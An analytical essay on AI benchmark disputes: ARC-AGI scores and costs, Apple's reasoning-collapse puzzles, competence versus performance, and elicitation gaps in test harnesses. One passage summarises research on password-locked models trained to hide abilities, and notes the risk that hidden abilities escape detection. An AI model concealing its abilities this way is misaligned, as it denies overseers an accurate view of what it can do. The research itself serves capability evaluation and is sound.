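| A breakthrough and a new way to scale (Lambert) | Reasoning models will speed up AI progress | The gains extend beyond one test, and the cost will fall | Faster AI research, and cheaper models that change software work |
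| Proof that the old scaling had failed (Chollet) | Bigger models trained on more data are not enough for AGI | o3 is a new kind of system that recombines knowledge while answering | Under 30% for o3 on ARC-AGI-2, and quickly falling costs |
| Costly search (Mitchell) | A high score need not reflect human-like abstraction | Over 1,000 attempts per task defeat the purpose of the test | A possible failure on variants of the puzzles or on the same ideas elsewhere |
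| Training on the format (raised by Mitchell, and by Pfister and Jud) | The score partly reflects practice | The 300 training puzzles made a large difference | A lower score for a model without that practice |
| A narrow puzzle (Pfister and Jud) | Trying out huge numbers of solutions cannot lead to AGI | ARC puzzles share one structure, and solvers can check a rule before answering | Little success where nobody can test a solution in advance |

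Some of these readings are compatible. Chollet himself called the result "a genuine breakthrough" while denying that o3 was AGI.

Classing o3 as something different also let him keep his long-held view that large language models could not adapt to new problems. His explanation partly predated o3, since he had already described program search guided by deep learning as the best path to AGI. But he listed two ways o3 did not match that description. Its "programs" were in ordinary language, and it depended on reasoning that people had written and labelled. If Lambert is right that o3 was a single language model, Chollet's claim survives only in a narrower form, that training bigger models on more text was not enough. The slow progress between 2020 and early 2024 supports that version well.

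Pfister and Jud attributed o3's score to "massive trialling" of combinations of known operations. They argued that people get only one or a few tries in many real situations. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try out manoeuvres until one avoids a crash. Their description fits the run with 1,024 attempts better than the run with six, which had already scored 75.7%. The model may also have tried many rules within each attempt, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI did not publish the model's reasoning in enough detail.

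The objection that ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to search is stronger, because Chollet's team had recognised the problem before o3 existed. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries in the 2020 competition between them solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of simple programs. But such tasks can't explain o3's whole score either. If the semi-private set contained the same share of them and o3 solved them all, it must still have solved about three-quarters of the rest to reach 87.5%.

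### The released model and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues began developing ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. It still uses grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. A solver may have to crop a grid, resize the objects in it and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In other puzzles, each step depends on the previous result. These features make it much harder to find a rule by trying combinations.

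In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported scores for two reasoning settings.

| Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% |

Chollet's forecast of under 30% was right but not risky, because he was helping to design the test to be hard for AI and already had early results from it. ARC-AGI-2's designers say that scores below 5% mean very little, because a model can get them by accident. The result shows that o3 had not learned to solve grid puzzles in general, but it doesn't show how close o3 was to doing so.

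The public model's lower scores on ARC-AGI-1 appear to support the explanation that the earlier model did well because it had trained on the format, since OpenAI said that it had not trained the public model directly on the puzzles. But the company had also changed the model, given it less computation and tuned it for chat, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered. If none of the other changes raised the score, practice on the format accounts for at most the difference between 75.7% and 53%, or about 23 points. The public model still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the internet.

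The model's score from a run at the "high" setting depends heavily on an auxiliary hypothesis about missing data. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize excluded the run from its leaderboard because the model returned too few answers. It also warned that answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first, which makes the 82% misleading.

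Writers with long timelines took o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 as strong evidence for their view. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Bouchard (2025) called it clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence. Bouchard expected models to be only "somewhat better" in two years, and recommended the ARC-AGI leaderboards as the best measure of progress towards AGI that Bouchard knew of. Bouchard also said in advance that a high score would not show that a system was AGI.

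### The dispute over human performance

ARC Prize lists human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, but Bouchard's comparison used a different measure from the same organisers, the average score for individual people, which is 60%.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on a large pool of candidate puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. The 100% therefore means that each puzzle could be solved by somebody, not that any one person scored 100%. Participants succeeded in 62% of their attempts on the original pool. On the puzzles the researchers kept, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by task. For ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the usual human figures of 97% and 98% are the scores of two individuals.

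In a discussion under Bouchard's post, Greg Colbourn objected that the 100% standard compares a single AI with the combined performance of about 400 people. He suggested that a fair comparison would also combine the results of different AI systems. According to ARC Prize's report on o3, a large group of low-cost competition entries together solved 81% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while the best single entry had solved about 55%.

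Bouchard replied that the volunteers may have given up too easily. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solved task, plus a payment for attending, so they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle and moving on to an easier one. Colbourn doubted that people would lack motivation when they could earn $5 for a couple of minutes' work. Both explanations may be partly right. A trial that gave people a fixed set of puzzles and plenty of time would show how much of the gap came from skipping.

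The choice of baseline changes the date at which AI reaches human level on this test by many months. Models had passed the 60% average by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8%, but they still had not reached 100% in November. Bouchard deserves some credit for choosing the lower figure, which is less favourable to long timelines, before models were close to it.

### What happened to the cost

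The cost of high scores on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen sharply, which would be unexpected if o3's success had depended mainly on enormous computation. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, about 390 times less than o3's high-compute run a year earlier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches to the puzzles and argues that this fall largely reflects fewer parallel attempts rather than more efficient reasoning.

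Their arithmetic is correct. Reducing the number of attempts from 1,024 to 6 cuts the cost by a factor of about 170, so o3's cheaper run cost only a little more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro. But fewer attempts would also have lowered o3's score to 75.7%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than that. Developers could do without the extra attempts only because the model had become better at using the remaining computation.

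Other models in the same survey are harder to reconcile with its explanation.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |

By the latest estimate, a single attempt by o3 cost about $4.50. Opus 4.6 cost less than half as much per task, and Gemini 3 Flash about one twenty-sixth as much. Fewer attempts cannot explain these lower prices, because every task takes at least one. Gemini 3 Flash also cost less than a person, whose time Vahdati and colleagues value at $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle.

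A lower price does not necessarily mean less computation, since chips improve and companies can cut their margins. Developers may also have moved the computation from answering questions to training models. Chollet and colleagues report a sign of this in *ARC Prize 2025*. The grids reach a model as numbers, and the testers' prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless used the correct colours in its reasoning, so its training data probably included many ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concluded that models were now overfitting to both versions of the test, meaning adapting to its particular style, but could not say how much this had raised scores.

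This changes the sceptical explanation from heavy computation to heavy practice. Chollet had warned in 2019 that training data can produce skill, so the change is less convenient than it may look. But it does mean giving up the original objection, because somebody who dismissed o3 for costing thousands of dollars a task cannot use the same reason to dismiss a model that costs 17 cents.

### Above 90% on ARC-AGI-2

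Scores on the second test rose almost as far as those on the first. In November 2025 the winning competition entry reached 24% at $0.20 a task, and in December GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% at $15.72. Bouchard had said it would be no surprise if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026, and it was. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% that November.

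Scores rose from about 3% to over 90% in less than 15 months. Bouchard's "somewhat better" was a poor forecast by the measure Bouchard had recommended. Since Bouchard had always denied that a high score would amount to AGI, the result doesn't refute long timelines. But anyone who counted the 3% as strong evidence that AGI was far off should also count the later rise as evidence that it is nearer.

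In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining rules. By November the best model scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second. Weaker models still showed a large drop. Reflection's Beam 1.0, for instance, scored 74.0% and 23.5%. The drop therefore seems to shrink as models improve, rather than reflect a limit they all share.

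Computation on the scale of o3's expensive run does not explain the rise well either. By early 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $13.62 a task, less than one three-hundredth of what o3's run had cost per task on the easier ARC-AGI-1. That price was still more than 20 times what Vahdati and colleagues estimated a person's time on each puzzle was worth. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching high accuracy on the puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas.

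### The explanations that held up

Lambert and Chollet both predicted the fall in costs. Chollet advised readers to plan for AI that could compete with human work on price "within a fairly short timeline". The later results support this auxiliary hypothesis more clearly than the others. It helps the short-timeline camp by removing one reason to discount expensive results, but it doesn't show that skill at puzzles carries over to other work.

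The heavy-computation objection accurately described o3's 1,024-attempt run, but it wrongly treated the price of the first success as a lasting feature of the method. Its underlying principle was reasonable, and critics did not invent it after o3 had passed. Mitchell notes that Chollet's original paper had already suggested that intelligent systems should use little computation on a new task. A critic who applies the objection to another expensive result should say how far the cost would have to fall, and by when, for the objection to stop applying.

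There is now more evidence that models practiced on the test's format, but the extent of that practice is unknown. The narrow-puzzle explanation has had mixed results. It correctly implied that o3 would struggle with more complex rules, but later models overcame that difficulty. The best ones also score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where they have to discover the rules by acting. These tests mostly do not address Pfister and Jud's larger claim, which concerns problems where nobody can test a solution in advance.

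Mitchell's question about abstraction led to the most informative new test. She had asked in 2024 whether a system that solves a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models five further tasks for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle:

- write the rule as a program
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
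- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models solved 63 to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58%. On 50 newly made puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%. Models often made mistakes on the other tasks even when they had written a correct program for the rule, so failure to find the rule cannot explain those mistakes.

Part of the gap is due to the scoring. A solver with an independent 90% chance on each of five tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues compared asking five different kinds of question with asking one kind five times. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had previously passed in full, the five different kinds exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated kind in 20.2%, a real but modest difference.

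The study also used mostly low reasoning settings, and newer models had overtaken the ones it tested by the time it was published. It did not measure how often ordinary people pass all five tasks. Someone who expects long timelines can fairly cite it as evidence that a high ARC-AGI score overstates a model's grasp of the rules, but treating the gap as lasting would repeat the mistake people made about o3's cost. The next step is to test the newest models on the same 50 puzzles at their highest reasoning settings, along with people who have never seen the puzzles.

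## When a system's failure is evidence that it lacks an ability

The models that solved ARC puzzles but failed Mitchell's further tasks may not have grasped the rules, or something else about those tasks may have caused the failures. Linguists and psychologists separate such cases by distinguishing competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Someone who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks the competence.

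Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same allowances for machines as psychologists make for infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists avoided this problem by using puppet shows in which some objects floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects than at objects resting on a surface, so they did expect unsupported things to fall.

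The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he didn't have to speak, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

### Hidden abilities and false successes

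Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence in a way that doesn't require a model to "know" anything. It is the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, whereas performance is how closely actual behaviour meets that standard. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can lower a model's performance:

- an extra demand in the task, such as answering in an unfamiliar format
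- too little computation while answering
- interference inside the model, for instance from memorised answers that override a general method it has also learned

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives an example of a test that makes extra demands on a model. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. Another is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often did better with the second method. The first method also tests whether a model can make an explicit judgment about grammar, which small models of that time often did badly.

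Missing instructions can also make a system fail at a task it is able to do. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, one study found that people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. But the people had received training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

It is also a mistake to credit a success to an ability that didn't produce it. A student who cheats or a model that has memorised leaked answers can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that recognised skin cancer in photographs partly by detecting rulers, which were less likely to appear in photographs of harmless tumours.

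Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence almost only to successes. Both camps can avoid this by using the checklist's last question and doubting welcome results as readily as unwelcome ones.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed study of failure in models trained for long reasoning. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

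| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs |
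| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. For two of the puzzles, the researchers put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same size.

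Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". People soon used the result to argue for long timelines. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) cites one example, a Wall Street Journal piece headed "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon". The inference relied on the auxiliary hypothesis that only weak reasoning had lowered the scores, which critics attacked within days.

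### The replies and the reruns

The most damaging reply was that some of the puzzles were impossible. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers had included such puzzles and counted it as a failure when models didn't solve them. They dropped these puzzles from a revised version of their paper.

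Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. But impossible puzzles explain only part of Apple's result, because most of the models Apple tested already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. Gemini easily solved puzzles of that size with nearly the same prompts, so that difference was probably due to the models.

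Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers. He estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for a 13-disk solution, which needs about 82,000. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks.

Lawsen at first overestimated the length of the answers. After correcting the estimate, he suggested that models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But a model that only stops early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically after only 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require.

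Two reruns tested the point. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, used software to track the disks and block illegal moves, so the model only had to choose the next move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on smaller puzzles than before, often because they got stuck in loops. The second rerun is weaker evidence because it used only one run per model and didn't use the versions trained for long reasoning.

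The third reply was that the models could answer in another form. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to give firm figures. Apple's researchers answered that programs for this puzzle are well known and probably appear in the training data. They compared a model that uses one to a student who asks to use software in an exam on integrating by hand. This is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning. But a model that can write the program has the method in some form, so its failure to list the moves must come at least partly from difficulty carrying out the method.

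### What remained of the finding

The suddenness of the collapse is weaker evidence of a missing ability than it looks, because a small, constant error rate per move can cause a sharp drop in score as puzzles get longer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A model would get that result if it made each of the 255 moves correctly 99.3% of the time, independently of the others. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve 66% of six-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk ones.

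A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, however. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Something about the larger puzzles made individual moves less reliable.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a later study with a co-author from Apple, came closer to identifying the obstacle. It put the solution method in the prompt and made a fresh request for every move, showing the model only the current position. This generally worked better than letting the model continue from its own earlier text. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini then made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step, which is low enough that repeated attempts and voting can correct them. Another group used a similar method to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error.

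Splitting up the work helped less with Checker Jumping. In a few hard positions, o4-mini chose the wrong move more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong move too. Pushkin and Abbé had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. It then solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, whereas handling every move separately had failed with more than 11.

Some newer models also do better without such help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 coped with the fourth level of its Tower of Hanoi test, while every other model tested collapsed at that level.

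The best evidence about recent models comes from a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) generated random logical formulas. For each formula, they gave a model 32 examples and the terms found so far, and asked for the next term. The more terms the model was given, the more it had to calculate. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

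| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

Because the formulas were random, the models can't have memorised the answers. They had to work out what to calculate and write code to do it. Koplow and colleagues also let two small models solve a step by running code, then stopped them from running any more code. The models could still see their working program and revise their answers three times, but they did no better than chance. So the benefit came from running the code, not from extra attempts.

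Apple's finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. Models in 2025 could not reliably carry out long sequences of simple steps in their own text, even when they had the method, and models in 2026 have the same weakness on longer calculations. The evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning is much weaker. In September 2026, fifteen months after Apple's paper, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Koplow and colleagues cite it as a sign that language models can solve some problems unlike those they were trained on.

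### When an excuse is fair

These reruns suggest three conditions for excusing a failure.

1. Somebody can name the obstacle precisely enough for others to tell whether it is present.
2. Testers can remove it.
3. The score rises when they do.

The conditions guard against the common abuse of invoking performance limits ad hoc to save a theory. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns of this and notes that even in research on humans, people rarely supply independent evidence for those limits. If testers remove the obstacle and the score stays low, as with Nim, the failure is stronger evidence than before that the system lacks the ability.

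We can test the rule on human cases. A student fails to solve a long mathematical problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. Most people would excuse the first attempt, and this excuse meets the rule's three conditions. Another student fails a Mandarin exam and blames the lack of an interpreter. This excuse also meets all three conditions, since an interpreter would certainly raise the score. Yet nobody would accept it, because the interpreter would be the one who understood Mandarin.

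The rule therefore needs a fourth condition, that the help must not supply the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf's definition includes this condition by counting a demand as auxiliary only if it is independent of that ability. The table applies all four conditions to the dispute over Apple's paper.

| Excuse | Did removing the obstacle help? | Did the help supply the ability? | Verdict |
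|---|---|---|---|
| Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible | Yes | No | Fair for six or more pairs, irrelevant to three |
| The answer was too long to write | Not at eight disks | No | Fair from about 13 disks, unfair at eight |
| The model's own earlier text got in the way | Yes, in later models | Partly, because software divided up the work | Fair in a test of single moves, doubtful in a test of long tasks |
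| The model had to list moves and couldn't use a program | Yes | Yes, if the test is of unaided calculation | Fair only if the test is of solving the problem |

The last verdict depends on the test's purpose, which testers should decide before they see the score. Apple's researchers were right to exclude code because they wanted to know what models can do unaided. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace an engineer has no reason to exclude it, because engineers use computers.

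### Abilities that appear only under special conditions

Needing support doesn't show that a system lacks an ability. People need pen and paper for long division, but the ability to divide belongs to the person. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a similar point about memory. A model that fails after testers remove its stored notes may have lost something it needs to use an ability, which doesn't mean that the notes had the ability.

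But the phrase "ideal conditions" in Millière and Rathkopf's definition is as vague as "at its best" until someone specifies the tools and the budget. The conditions should also match those the system would have in use. A model that writes and runs its own code, as in the experiment with logical formulas, can still be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiment, people supplied the solution method and divided the task into moves. That shows the model can make the moves, but not that it could have done the whole task alone.

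A system's failures also have to be compared with how people actually perform. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence. Few people could dictate all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and we wouldn't take their mistakes as proof that they can't reason.

People with long timelines can still reasonably argue from the surviving result that small errors could add up in the same way over a long negotiation or research project. Code keeps a model from failing only when the code can do the intermediate steps, and many steps in this kind of work need judgment. To test the argument, researchers could give models such projects at several lengths, with every tool a human worker would have, and see whether their success rate falls faster with length than people's does.

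## Elicitation gaps and unhobbling as explanations of low scores

People with short timelines often respond to a model's low score by saying that the testers didn't elicit, or bring out, everything it could do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given set-up and its score in the best available one. If a model solves 20% of a set of tasks from a plain prompt and 45% with better tools and a larger budget, the gap is at least 25 percentage points.

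This definition needs a restriction because, as with Apple's puzzles, the set-up must not supply the ability being tested. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models into games without instructions, released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves people had made. If that counted as a set-up, even the weakest model would have a very large elicitation gap.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the related word "unhobbling" in his 2024 argument for short timelines. It means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the abstract of a talk he gave, lists three trends. Growth in computing power and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. The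 third trend was unhobbling, which would turn chatbots into agents. Aschenbrenner expected another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the jump from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* describes many unhobbling gains as obvious and easy to get. Models have since become agents, as the chapter predicted. But its abstract gives yearly rates for computing power and algorithms and none for unhobbling, so a forecaster can use unhobbling to explain a jump of almost any size.

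In practice, "unhobbling" covers training new models as well as removing limits on existing ones. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* traces the history of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that researchers applied to GPT-3 from outside. OpenAI developed it internally and then built it into the training of a new model, o1.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that a model failed because it was "hobbled" may be making any of three claims.

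| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can already do the task in a better set-up | The same model scores higher without further training |
| The model could do it after a little cheap training | The model scores higher after training on a few examples |
| A later model will do it | A later model scores higher in the same set-up |

Only the claim about a better set-up concerns an elicitation gap. Further training may teach a model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had, though the amount of training helps indicate which happened. Twenty worked examples might show a model what format to answer in, but they are unlikely to teach it algebra from scratch.

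The claim that a later model will manage the task is a forecast, and it can be true even if the low score measured the current model accurately. A forecaster who makes this claim has therefore accepted the low score and needs evidence about the rate of progress, not about the test.

### How researchers measure the gap

Nobody knows what the best possible set-up is, so researchers can only estimate the gap's minimum size. A sound procedure is to improve the set-up on practice tasks, stop changing it, and then run the model on separate tasks. Testers should first repair faults such as a broken tool, truncated instructions or a limit that ends the run too early. These faults have nothing to do with the model's ability, and the same repair works on every task. If the model reasons badly about a difficult idea and nobody can find a general remedy, testers should count that as a failure.

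Testing the chosen set-up on separate tasks matters because its high score may be due to chance. Suppose researchers try ten equally good set-ups, each giving a model an independent 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The best of the ten scores will be about 37% on average. Researchers who compared it with a typical score would report a gap of about seven points that does not exist. On new tasks, the same set-up would score about 30% on average.

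Researchers can also test elicitation methods on a model whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password by training the models further. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover an ability fully. Training on one hidden ability sometimes recovered others too, even some with a different password.

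These results support the claim that a little training can reveal abilities a model already has. Greenblatt and Roger warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability is greater than that of the people who would demonstrate it. That problem grows as models become more capable than people. Abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden may also be easier to recover than those a model has never used.

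### ARC-AGI-3 at launch

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best-documented case of an elicitation gap. Each of its 135 games is played on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and has to work out what they do and how to win. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The organisers use another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keep the last 55 for their competition.

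The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model finishes in *a*, it earns about

(h / a)²

of the credit for that level. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level at human speed would score 6.7%.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored far below that. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. The technical report's April figures differ slightly but are also below 1%.

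The organisers had considered whether the set-up caused the low scores. They hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The organisers concluded that models could read the games well enough and that hand-built strategies did not carry over to unfamiliar games. The evidence on carry-over is mixed, because the game with the 97.1% score is not one of the three that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the builders' targets. The experiment also could not rule out a fault in the ordinary set-up that made all the games harder.

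Two newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its analysts reviewed 160 recordings and attributed the failures to the models' reasoning. Models identified what a key did but could not turn it into a general rule, or mistook a game for a familiar one such as Tetris. They also finished levels without understanding them. For example, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required the real rule, which it never found.

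### The two settings

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "terribly low" and took it as a sign that AI still struggled with the kind of intelligence people use on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI was puzzled, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished commercial video games. ARC Prize's analysis of the earlier failures prompted OpenAI staff to examine the model's attempts, and they found two faults in the set-up.

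OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains both settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

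OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% score that people often compare with 38.3% comes from a different set of games.

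The 38.3% can't be converted into a semi-private score because ARC Prize's technical report describes the private games as much more difficult, whereas its testing policy says the public ones are harder. For the same reason, the result did not show that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games.

OpenAI had a fair excuse for Sol's low score. It named the obstacle, removed it and got a higher score, and neither setting contained any information about the games. Chollet mostly accepted the excuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He saw some risk of treating companies unequally, but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

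Chollet's reply was consistent with his argument in March that a general intelligence should not need hand-crafted help with each new task, since memory of one's own reasoning isn't help of that kind. But ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis now looks less secure, at least for GPT-5.5. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily finish a level without learning the game. Memory loss is a less obvious explanation for mistaking a game for Tetris. Testers would have to run GPT-5.5 with the new settings to find out how much of the failure memory loss explains.

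The human comparison also needed correcting. The Algorithmic Bridge put people's scores reliably above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human attempts at these games, of which 145 (42%) completed every level. All 10 people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one.

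### How much came from the new model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better in both kinds of set-up. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with its "Standard harness" and with a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
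| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

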